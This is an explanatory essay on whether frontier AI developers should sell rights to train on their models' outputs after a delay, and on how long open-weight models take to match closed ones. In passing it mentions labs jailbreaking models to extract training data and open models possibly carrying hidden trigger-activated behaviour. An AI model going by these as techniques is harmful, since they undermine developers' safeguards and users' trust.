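# How long to wait before letting others train on a frontier AI model

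## Training on a stronger model's outputs, and the proposal to permit it after a delay

Distillation means training one AI model, called the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, called the teacher. AI companies regularly distil their own models, often to turn a large, expensive model into a small, cheap one, but they do not let customers do this. Anyone who pays to use OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude agrees not to train a competing model on its outputs.

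In 2026, critics of that ban in the United States said that Chinese developers were ignoring it and giving away the resulting models, while American companies that obeyed it had to learn from the Chinese models. Some investors and policy writers suggested a compromise in which a developer would forbid training on its newest model's outputs for a while, then sell permission to do so, including to competitors. Here, *training rights* means that permission, and *release delay* means the wait before it begins.

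The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital published a version of this proposal that doesn't specify the length of the delay. A delay of one week would leave almost no time for the developer to earn back what the model cost, or for people guarding against its more dangerous skills to prepare. After a delay of several years, the permission might be worthless because open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify) could already have reached the same level.

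### What a student can learn from

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. A teacher model can therefore supply its finished text, the intermediate steps it wrote before answering (its *reasoning trace*), or the probabilities themselves.

A small invented example shows how much these differ. Pens cost 2 dollars for three; what do twelve pens cost? The right answer is 8 dollars. Suppose that the teacher and the untrained student give these probabilities to three possible answers:

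| Answer | Teacher | Student before training |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 24 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

If the student trains on text, the teacher provides only the answer, "8", with no indication of why it is right. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gave to that answer, here −ln 0.50, or about 0.69. Training changes the student's parameters to lower this penalty, which reaches zero only when the student gives 8 a probability of 1.

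A reasoning trace supplies the hint, for example by stating that twelve pens make four groups of three, and that four groups at 2 dollars each cost 8 dollars. The training loss now covers every token of the working, so the student trains on the grouping step it was missing when it favoured 24 (the price if each pen cost 2 dollars).

With the probabilities, a developer can compare the student's whole column with the teacher's. A common penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each answer, it multiplies the teacher's probability by the natural logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's, then adds up the results. Here that is 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.50) + 0.08 × ln(0.08/0.40) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.10), or about 0.37. It is zero when the two columns match. A customer who could see only text would have to ask the same question perhaps a hundred times and count the answers to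 roughly estimate the teacher's column.

Outsiders rarely get all of this. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a tutorial on the site where most developers share open models, classes matching the probabilities as a "white-box" method, which needs access to the teacher's internals. Training on text also works on a black box, such as a model offered through a commercial service. A service that returned probabilities for only the few most likely tokens would reveal part of the richer signal. Developers of closed models (models that customers can use only through a company's service) often hide the reasoning traces. Nathan Lambert, who has built open models at the research institute Ai2, wrote in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that some Chinese labs work around the intended use of these services to get more reasoning data. Anyone who downloads an open-weight teacher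 can read its traces and compute every probability.

The newest methods rely on the teacher's probabilities. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer and the teacher scores each token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, gives one score for the whole attempt. According to Hugging Face, Qwen3's developers reported that this method took about a tenth of the computing hours of reinforcement learning and gave better results. Nvidia used more than ten specialised teachers in this way for its Nemotron 3 Ultra. A rival that can see only the teacher's text cannot copy the method exactly, but it can ask the teacher to write answers for the student to learn from, choose the better of two answers, or check the student's work.

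A licence to train on a model's "outputs" needs to define that term. Two developers could sell training rights after the same delay, but if one included reasoning traces and the other provided only the answers, their buyers would receive very different training data.

### What the developers' terms forbid

Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* gives the rule for Claude. Customers own what Claude writes for them and may use it to train models that do not compete with Anthropic's, such as tools for sentiment analysis, summarisation or semantic search. They may not use it to train general-purpose chatbots or models for open-ended text generation, or help a third party to do so. The page also prohibits "using Outputs as training targets for models", with no qualification. Read literally, that would rule out the permitted sentiment classifier too, since the obvious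 way to build one is to train it on examples labelled by Claude. Presumably Anthropic means only competing models here as well.

An undated version of OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which still names ChatGPT Team and DALL·E, contains a similar clause. Customers own their output but may not use it to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services. Two exceptions let customers use output to train models that mainly classify or organise data, if they do not distribute or sell those models, and to fine-tune models that OpenAI provides for the purpose. A separate clause forbids "model extraction or stealing attacks". The wording may have changed since, but in 2026 Sequoia and Lambert both described the ban on competing models as still in the terms.

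In both cases the customer owns the text and gives up one use of it by contract. A developer could therefore sell training rights without any new law. Anthropic's page forbids training "without our written permission", so the rules already allow for permission, but there is no market for it.

Anthropic gives a safety reason and a commercial reason for its rule. Models trained on Claude's outputs will not have Claude's safety measures, and Anthropic cannot see how anyone uses them. Customers who train such models would also be using Anthropic's investment to build direct competitors to it. The commercial harm shrinks as a model ages and earns back its cost. The safety risk depends on whether other people have built defences by the time the training is permitted, so the two reasons could justify very different delays.

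Interconnects describes the ban in the companies' terms as a grey area that has gone largely unenforced. Before the recent action against Chinese companies, Lambert knew of only one prominent case in which a developer had restricted a corporate customer. When a lawyer for OpenAI asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk first answered that AI companies generally distil one another, then said "Partly" when pressed for a yes.

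The term's boundaries are also unclear. Lambert describes a developer that uses GPT to make training data for a small model that turns PDF files into clean text. The small model then processes many documents, and the developer trains a new large model on the result. It is hard to say whether GPT counts as the large model's teacher. Anyone who sells training rights, or bans training without them, has to decide which models in such a chain are covered.

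### How the question arose in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude without permission. From the developer's point of view, such unauthorised training is *leakage*, whether it is direct or through intermediaries. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* argued that it threatens national security, because models built this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards and foreign governments could put them to military or surveillance use. Politicians quickly took up the issue. By the time Lambert wrote *The distillation panic*, a congressional committee had passed a bill on the subject, an executive order was calling for action, and Congress was looking into American companies that build on Chinese models.

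Quite a few American companies train on the outputs of Chinese models. Interconnects notes that Nvidia's recent Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models. The case that drew the most comment was Inkling, an open-weight model released in July by Thinking Machines, the American company led by Mira Murati. Thinking Machines pre-trained it from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Pre-training gives a model its general knowledge, and post-training then makes it useful for tasks such as coding. According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, Inkling's post-training began with synthetic data from open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Most of the computing power for post-training then went into reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts at tasks.

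Kimi K2.5's outputs thus helped Inkling early in its training, and Inkling went on to surpass Kimi on some tasks. In the company's own comparison, Inkling scored 63.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line coding, against 51.3% for Kimi. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Inkling scored 46.0% and Kimi 50.2% when both could use tools. People outside the company can't tell from these figures how Inkling would have done without the data from Kimi.

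Moonshot released Kimi K3 the same month, and it nearly matched the most capable publicly available American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had considered sanctions against Chinese labs accused of stealing American research through distillation.

Much of the technology industry responded on 24 July with *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter organized by Nvidia. It asked Washington not to restrict open-weight models. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison found only its support for distillation surprising. The letter calls distillation a widely used technique and warns policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. It says targeted legal and commercial frameworks should deal with "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed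 models".

The first version of the letter had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and the startup investor Y Combinator. The later list has more than two hundred. Google and OpenAI signed only after news coverage of their absence, as Techdirt recounts. OpenAI could sign without changing its terms, because the letter contains no request that developers let competitors train on their outputs. Both a paid licence and the existing bans would fit under "commercial frameworks". The letter is better evidence that many companies want to keep open-weight models legal than that they support training rights.

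### Sequoia's framework

The most concrete proposal for training rights is Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, which Dean Meyer and Konstantine Buhler wrote in July 2026. According to the essay, Chinese open-weight models gain capability from American frontier models through unauthorised distillation, and Western companies then lawfully train on those Chinese models. The American models' terms of use forbid American companies from training their own models on them directly. The essay cites a report that Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 1% of new adaptations of open models in January 2024 and 69% by February 2026.

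Meyer and Buhler attribute only part of the Chinese lead in open models to distillation. They also credit Chinese labs' excellent researchers, substantial computing power and strong base models. They say distillation helps with the last and most expensive stage, turning a good base model into a nearly frontier one. They worry too that new Chinese models could stop being available abroad. Companies could keep using the models they have already downloaded, but their products would fall behind without new versions, and Reuters had reported that Chinese authorities were discussing limits on overseas access. Security is another concern, because having a model's weights does not let a company prove that the model has no hidden behaviour set off by a rare trigger.

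The proposed remedy has three parts. Western companies should keep building their own base models. The government and the labs should keep making foreign distillation harder, with identity checks and action against proxy services that disguise where requests come from. The third part, which is new, is what Sequoia Capital calls "controlled teacher access". Frontier developers would sell structured training rights to verified companies in Western and allied countries, and would meter and audit their use. The rights would cover defined capabilities, and access would lag behind the frontier. The most sensitive biological and cyber skills could stay restricted. If no voluntary market appeared, the US government could make such access a condition of major federal AI contracts.

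The essay does not specify how long the delay should be. It lists this as a topic for debate, along with the price, which buyers to allow and which skills to restrict.

That omission matters more than it may seem to, because the plan would let buyers choose whether to release their students openly. Once a licensed company publishes its student's weights, anyone can use them or train on the student's outputs, including the foreign labs that verification was meant to shut out. Verification and auditing control only who gets direct access to the teacher, so for openly released students, most of the protection comes from the delay and whatever skills the seller holds back.

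Sequoia is also an interested party. As a venture capital firm, it earns its money from stakes in startups, and many startups would gain from cheaper models that they can own and modify. The essay praises Reflection, a startup that builds open models. But funds with large holdings in OpenAI and Anthropic would lose if cheap student models undercut those companies. The two took over 60% of the venture money committed to American startups in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook figures cited in Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026). These interests don't refute the argument about the detour, but they are a reason to look for outside evidence on the price and the delay.

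### Abolish the bans, leave them alone, or enforce them

A few days later, Ben Thompson took up the same detour in his technology newsletter, Stratechery, and drew a more radical conclusion. *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* calls for a law declaring that collecting data to train models is fair use, which would protect the frontier labs from copyright claims. The law would also void terms of service that forbid distillation, at least for American companies. Thompson argues that the labs built their models by distilling the open internet, so they are badly placed to object when others distil them. He also argues that distillation consists of sending ordinary requests to a service and is close to impossible to stop.

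Thompson's proposed law would set the release delay at zero. He thinks the frontier labs would survive this comfortably. They offer each level of ability months before their competitors do and use that time to cut the cost of serving it, and he expects revenue from running models to outgrow the cost of training them. But he also says that distillation gives Chinese labs a big advantage, and legal distillation from the first day would presumably give American rivals one too, which would shorten the lead his argument relies on. Whether the frontier labs would lose a few weeks of that lead or most of it is an empirical question, and the case for a delay of zero depends on the answer.

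Lambert (2026) opposes any concession on distillation. *6 months to live for open models* calls the campaign against it regulatory capture, since the only remedies under discussion would greatly benefit the companies that push for them. In his view, a ban on Chinese open-weight models would wreck the American businesses that adapt and serve them but barely hinder criminals, who could download the models anyway. He would let the labs enforce their own terms. He argues that if Anthropic's technology is as powerful as the company claims, the company should be able to secure its own service, and that it should not offer a truly dangerous capability through a public interface. In *The distillation panic*, he had already distinguished distillation from the jailbreaking and false identities that some labs use to obtain data, and called for action only against those abuses. Paid training rights fit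 poorly with this view because they assume that learning from another company's model requires its permission, a premise Lambert has spent much of 2026 trying to keep out of policy.

Anthropic did not sign the July letter, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position three days later. Anthropic does not want a ban on open-weight models, and Amodei calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". The company wants an end to "industrial-scale distillation operations", tighter controls on chips, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Amodei argues that distillation needs much less computing power than training from scratch, so it lets Chinese labs build better models than their supply of chips would otherwise allow. He thinks it can bring them within a few months of the American frontier, but not past it.

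Lambert asks why the company cannot simply keep distillers out. According to TNW (2026), Amodei concedes that a crackdown is "challenging" because a developer can often identify the accounts responsible only after substantial distillation has taken place. He concludes that governments must step in, but one could equally conclude, as Thompson does, that the ban is not worth keeping.

Amodei's argument is about a rival state, so it would not by itself rule out selling training rights to a vetted American company. But Anthropic objects on its help page to competitors of any nationality. Amodei also doubts that wide access to a capability helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, his example, a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while the defence would take years. A student model with open weights raises that problem no matter who trained it.

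### The delay and the lag

The release delay is easy to confuse with the *catch-up lag*. The release delay is a chosen waiting period between a model's release and the day others gain the right to train on it. The catch-up lag is the measured time between a closed model first reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model reaching the same level.

Suppose a closed model comes out on 1 January and the release delay is six months, so training rights begin on 1 July. Collecting the data, then training and testing the student, might take a buyer another three months. The student would then appear on 1 October, nine months after its teacher. If the catch-up lag without a licence is fourteen months, the licence makes an open-weight model of that ability available five months earlier, provided the student matches its teacher. If the lag is seven months, other open-weight models reach that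 level in August. The buyer has then paid for something it could have had sooner and for free, though it may still value an American origin or a cleaner legal position.

Training rights speed things up only when the delay plus the time needed to make the student model is less than the time open-weight models would take to catch up without them. Once open-weight models have caught up, the developer has no lead left for a longer delay to protect.

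The lag depends partly on the rules and how well they are enforced. Today's figure already includes the effect of any leakage, so better enforcement should lengthen it, while licensed student models with open weights would shorten it. A regulator that tied the delay to the latest measured lag would therefore partly be measuring the effect of its own earlier decisions. The lag also differs from skill to skill. An open-weight model can catch up in coding while it remains well behind in biology, and a single delay for the whole model would then be too long for coding and too short for biology.

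## How long open-weight models take to match closed ones

Recent estimates of how long open-weight models take to match closed ones range from about two to ten months. The estimates are based on different tests and different rules for deciding when one model has matched another.

Most estimates of the lag start from a chart of test scores over time. A line tracks the best score of any closed model so far, stepping up whenever a new model beats the record. Each leading open-weight model appears as a dot on the day its weights became public. The lag is the horizontal distance from the dot back to the line, which is the time since a closed model first scored that high. The vertical distance from the dot up to the line is the score gap, in points, on the day the open model came out.

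Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, drew this chart with the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, scored 337. The first closed model to score at least as high was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days.

The lag for the same model depends on which date is used. Moonshot unveiled it on 23 October and promised the weights for 4 November, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Counting to the unveiling gives 52 days. By 3 December, 93 days after Fable 5.1, no better open-weight model had appeared. For a policy on training rights, the date the weights were released seems the right one, because nobody outside Moonshot could download the model before then.

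The lag grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Suppose a new best open-weight model came out every 60 days, each 64 days behind closed models at release. The lag would climb from 64 days to 124 before each reset, averaging 94 days. So an estimate that averages over every day is longer than one that uses only release days, even if both use the same scores.

On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, which was 31 points more than Kimi. No open-weight model has reached 368 yet, so the chart does not yet show the lag at that score. Anyone setting a release delay wants to know how long a model released today will stay ahead, but the chart shows only lags that have already ended, and the next one could be longer or shorter.

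### Estimates of general ability

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, the group estimated that open-weight models had taken an average of 3.5 months to match closed models' scores, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average covers the range of scores that both had reached since January 2023. The score gap was about 7 points.

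That average combines very different cases. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4. But in the summer of 2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was briefly level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model, until OpenAI released o1-mini. Llama scored about two points lower, but Epoch counts two models as level if the difference between their scores is not statistically significant. Raschka, who compares the scores directly and uses a different index, puts Llama 71 days behind on the day it came out.

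Epoch repeated the exercise for 1 January to 28 May 2026 with a slightly different procedure. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. Epoch resampled the benchmark results many times, recalculated all the scores each time, and counted the closed model as significantly better if the open one beat it in fewer than 5% of the resamples. The average lag was four months. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points, which is roughly the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

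The 5% rule favors open-weight models. When Epoch required the open model to score higher than the closed one, the lag rose from four months to six.

Kimi K2.6, one of the models in Epoch's data, shows how this happens. It came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025, so by the strict rule Kimi was at least five months behind. But Gemini scored 153.5, less than two points higher, and the uncertainty ranges overlap widely (148 to 159 for Kimi and 151 to 161 for Gemini). If the resampling test treats Kimi as level with every model up to GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.2, the lag would be measured from 5 February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex came out with scores above 155. It would then be about two and a half months.

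Noisier scores produce shorter lags under the generous rule, because noise makes it harder to show that the closed model is better. The strict rule has the opposite weakness, since a half-point difference that might be chance can add months to the lag.

Raschka's series, which starts in May 2024, has no such allowance for chance. It puts DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind closed models at release and Kimi K3 95 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. By this measure, the American open-weight leader trails the Chinese one by about three months. Ergo's lag of about six months may be more relevant to the Western companies that Sequoia wants to help.

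Even for lags measured on release days, the choice of index can change the result a great deal. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (GitHub user yaroslavvb, 2026) applied the horizontal method to a different index, Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Of 324 open-weight models, 23 had set a new open record by 17 June 2026. Their lags ran from 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3, which came out in December 2024 and only matched Claude 3 Opus on this index. On Epoch's index, however, DeepSeek V3 scored 132.3, above Claude 3 Opus at 126.8. The first closed models to pass 132.3 there were o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024, which would make the lag about three and a half months.

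The longer figure is probably less reliable. The Intelligence Index consists of tests that are hard for today's models, so most models from 2023 and 2024 score poorly, and yaroslavvb warns that their ranking near the bottom is noisy.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open-source AI, used a measure that is easier to interpret. The nonprofit METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits growth curves to METR's data for open and closed models. In the September edition, closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones do, and that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. A factor of 1.74 is 0.8 of a doubling (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74), so open models lag by 0.8 × 5.5 months, or 4.4 months.

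Mozilla's estimate of 4.4 months agrees well with Epoch's four months, though Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction and gives no interval for the estimate. Mozilla's doubling time for open-weight models is 3.9 months, so they gain about 0.07 of a doubling on closed models each month. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months and then take the lead. That may happen, but a curve fitted to a few models is weak evidence for it.

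### Cyber skills

Several groups have measured the lag in hacking ability separately, since it affects how much time defenders get. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, ran two kinds of test for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) and found a lag of 4 to 7 months. In its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

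One test had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web application or working out what a compiled program does. The easiest need some technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest normally take someone with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older.

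In the other test, models had to carry out a whole attack on their own inside simulated company networks. In "The Last Ones", an attack takes 32 steps across about 20 computers, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. UK AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan.

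The seven-month end of the range is less certain than the four-month end because it comes from only a few simulated networks. UK AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. The simulations are easier than a real, well-guarded network because they have no defenders who react to an intrusion, but it is unclear whether this would lengthen or shorten the lag.

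The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2, using its own tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's cyber skills were similar to those of Opus 4.6, a lag of about four months. Across cyber, software, science and mathematics combined, GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months.

CAISI gets these figures with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates every model's ability and every task's difficulty together, based on which models solved which tasks. On CAISI's scale, a model that gains 400 points has ten times the odds of solving a task, so an even chance would become about 91%. The method lets CAISI compare models that were not all tested on the same tasks, but it assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability.

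Epoch's cyber index gave a slightly longer lag in October 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3, by then the best open-weight model, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. UK AISI called the April 2026 results of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 some of the largest jumps it had seen, and warned that its July figure did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat them. This unusually fast progress in closed models may explain the longer lag in October, but the two groups used different tests, so the lag may not have grown.

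Tests of Kimi K3 had already given some reason to expect trouble with that jump. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it together in July, a few days before its weights were due. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it significantly below the newest closed models, both at writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) and in The Last Ones. On ExploitBench, which has 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to the news site The Decoder. The American models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, in 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

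These scores measure a gap in capability rather than time, but they do set a minimum for the lag. GPT-5.5, a closed model from 23 April, had scored 40.7% on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests for its GLM-5.2 report. If those runs are comparable with Kimi K3's, K3 was still below GPT-5.5 when K3's weights were due on 27 July, so it was more than three months behind, though how much more is unknown. Both institutes also tested the closed models with their outer safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do, so the closed models' scores measure what the models can do rather than what the public can get from them.

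### One model, seven comparisons

The lag depends greatly on the test, as results for GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, show. Z.ai's launch announcement placed the model's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7, then two months old, and the newer Opus 4.8. The research firm SemiAnalysis tested it on long tasks for software agents, such as writing code from a command line and searching the web. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 on those tasks six months after GPT-5.2's release.

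| Who made the comparison | What they tested | Closed models at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, the developer | Coding | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| yaroslavvb | Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI | Cyber benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | All subjects together | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
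| Cloutier and colleagues | Tasks for agents | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| UK AISI | Simulated network attacks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The shortest estimate of the lag comes from Z.ai, the company selling GLM-5.2. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but disputed that it was so close to the frontier. In PortBench, a private software test that CAISI wrote, a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden tests check the result. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse on PortBench than Opus 4.6, which is older than both of the models in Z.ai's claim.

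In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by much more on a private test than on a public one. On SWE-bench Verified, a well-known public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%, a gap of about 6 points. On PortBench, the private test, they scored 41.7% and 78.0%, a gap of about 36 points.

One likely cause is that public tests leak into training. The questions are on the internet, so a developer that doesn't filter its data carefully will train on some of them. Developers can also train on practice tasks that closely resemble a popular test until the score rises, without copying any questions. Either way, the model does better on that test than on similar work elsewhere. Closed developers can do this too, but Epoch thinks open-weight developers do it more aggressively.

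One comparison estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. Each benchmark had score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and the lag was the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it. By spring 2026, open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

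If making a student takes three months, as in the earlier example, the release delay can be at most one month with a four-month lag and at most seven months with a ten-month lag.

Two problems make the longer figure less reliable. Some of the eight private benchmarks are only partly private. Also, the people who run them often use outside companies to host Chinese open-weight models, so that the questions don't reach the models' developers, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. That would make private tests look harder for open-weight models than they are. CAISI avoided this hosting problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers, where it first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. It still found the wide gap on PortBench, so bad hosting can't be the whole explanation.

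Test difficulty is another possible explanation. When most leading models score above 75% on a test, the best one has little room to score higher, and older public tests tend to be easier. Every model CAISI tested scored 95% or more on its three public mathematics competitions, so those tests could hardly have shown a gap. GLM-5.2's weakness on PortBench may be partly due to the test being harder, in addition to any leak.

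### Uneven skills and unreleased models

The lag differs by skill, so an average over many skills can be wrong for every one of them. Kimi K3 debuted in first place in a contest where developers vote on website code without knowing which model wrote it. It also nearly matched GPT-5.6 Sol on command-line tasks, scoring 88.3 against 88.8, according to Mozilla. But on professional knowledge work it was well behind Claude Fable 5. The gap was 92 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. Most of these results come from the models' own developers, so the near ties deserve some suspicion.

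Open-weight models also do worse on long documents. When models had to find several facts in a text of a million tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. Open-weight models seem to lag in reasoning about pictures as well. Epoch AI tested models on photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, and the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Open-weight models were about seven months behind, according to its *Open-weight models*.

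People who use the models daily sometimes disagree with the benchmarks too. Cloutier and colleagues' chart showed a lag of zero or less for agents, but they didn't believe it. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the combined tests they chose, yet they still prefer Fable for their own work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and partly to benchmarks being an imperfect measure of real work.

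All of these estimates also count from the day a closed model became public, although its developer had it earlier. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They assume that Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the release of Fable 5. Amazon's Ergo reached Fable 5's level 175 days after that release, or 289 days (more than nine months) after the assumed end of Mythos's training.

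That calculation is a little unfair to Amazon, which must also have had Ergo for some time before publishing it. A fair comparison would measure the time between the end of one model's training and the end of the other's, but companies rarely give those dates. Closed developers also keep some models to themselves. Epoch warns that its estimate of the lag may be too short because those models never get a score.

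A release delay starts on the day of release, so public dates are the right ones for working out when training rights would still be useful. The private months before release matter separately, because the developer can use the model for research or to build the next one before any rival can learn from it.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open-weight models take to match closed ones halves with every era of language models. They divide the history of these models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first important closed model of each. In the second era, when models learned to reason step by step, open-weight models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview. In the third, the era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months. The researchers expect each new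 era to begin with a closed developer jumping ahead, after which the others work out how it was done, partly through distillation.

Whether the lag halved depends on which closed model it is measured from. In the third era, GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the chosen benchmarks, and open-weight models took six months to pass GPT-5.2. The 8.5-month figure for o1-preview is also open to dispute. Cloutier and colleagues found DeepSeek-R1 12 points short of o1-preview in January 2025, and counted the gap as closed only when an improved version arrived in May. Raschka gives the original R1 a lag of 130 days, counted from o1-preview's release on 12 September 2024, so on that index R1 had already caught up in January. If the lag was 4.3 months in the second era and 4.8 to 6 months in the third, it did not halve.

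Other evidence is mixed on whether the lag is shrinking. UK AISI found that the cyber lag fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. The comparison of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private tests. Epoch's average rose from 3.5 months to 4, but 4 is well within the earlier estimate's interval of 1.1–5.3 months, and Epoch changed its procedure between the two estimates. Extending any of these trends to set a delay for 2027 would be unwise.

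### From large servers to a home computer

Few people can run the largest open-weight models themselves. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, which take up 3,000 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, a common compressed format. Holding them would take about 94 consumer graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. In practice, users rent servers or pay a company that does. Anyone who wants to run an equally good model at home has to wait for a smaller one.

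Epoch estimated in August 2025 that the best models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched the earlier frontier within a year, according to its collection of findings on open-weight models. That year starts at the closed model's release, so it includes the time large open-weight models take to catch up. If large open-weight models take about four months, models that fit on a consumer card take at most eight months more. This subtraction is rough because the two figures come from different dates and Epoch gives the year only as an upper limit.

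Mozilla's figures for September 2026 show the same spread as a difference in scores. The best model that runs on a single server was 10 points below the top of the Intelligence Index, and the best one for a single graphics card was 23 points below. GLM-5.2 and Claude Fable 5 were 9 points apart on that index in June. The 2025 estimate may also be too short for today's agents, which work through long tasks and need memory for everything they have read so far as well as for the model itself.

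The second stage matters for safety because a company that hosts an open-weight model can watch for misuse and close accounts, even though it has no control over other copies. Nobody can do either when the model runs on someone's own computer. A small licensed student model with open weights could shorten both stages.

### Reaching an old level and reaching the leader

Open-weight models that are "four months behind" will still trail the best closed models in four months, because closed developers will have released something better by then. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, level with GPT-5.4 from a few months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 was already at 60.

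Access to a given ability can widen while the leaders keep a lasting advantage. Once an open-weight model reaches a given level of ability, such as GPT-5.4's, anyone with the right hardware can use that ability freely from then on. But the most capable model at any given time has nearly always been closed. Interconnects describes open-weight models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Many customers still pay for the most intelligent model, while others switch to a cheap open one as soon as it can do the task they need.

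The difference in what open and closed models can do can grow even if the lag stays constant. If both improve at the rate Mozilla gives for closed models, open models can handle tasks of about 7 hours when closed ones can handle 12-hour tasks. Five and a half months later, closed models can handle 24-hour tasks and open ones can handle tasks of nearly 14 hours. The lag is still 4.4 months, but the difference in task length has grown from about 5 hours to about 10.

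Commercial and security concerns require different measurements. A developer worried about losing customers needs to know how its newest model compares with the best open-weight model on the work those customers do. A government worried about one dangerous skill needs to know when the first open-weight model will reach a fixed level of that skill, and the release of a more capable closed model does not delay that date.

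## What a stronger teacher adds to a rival's progress

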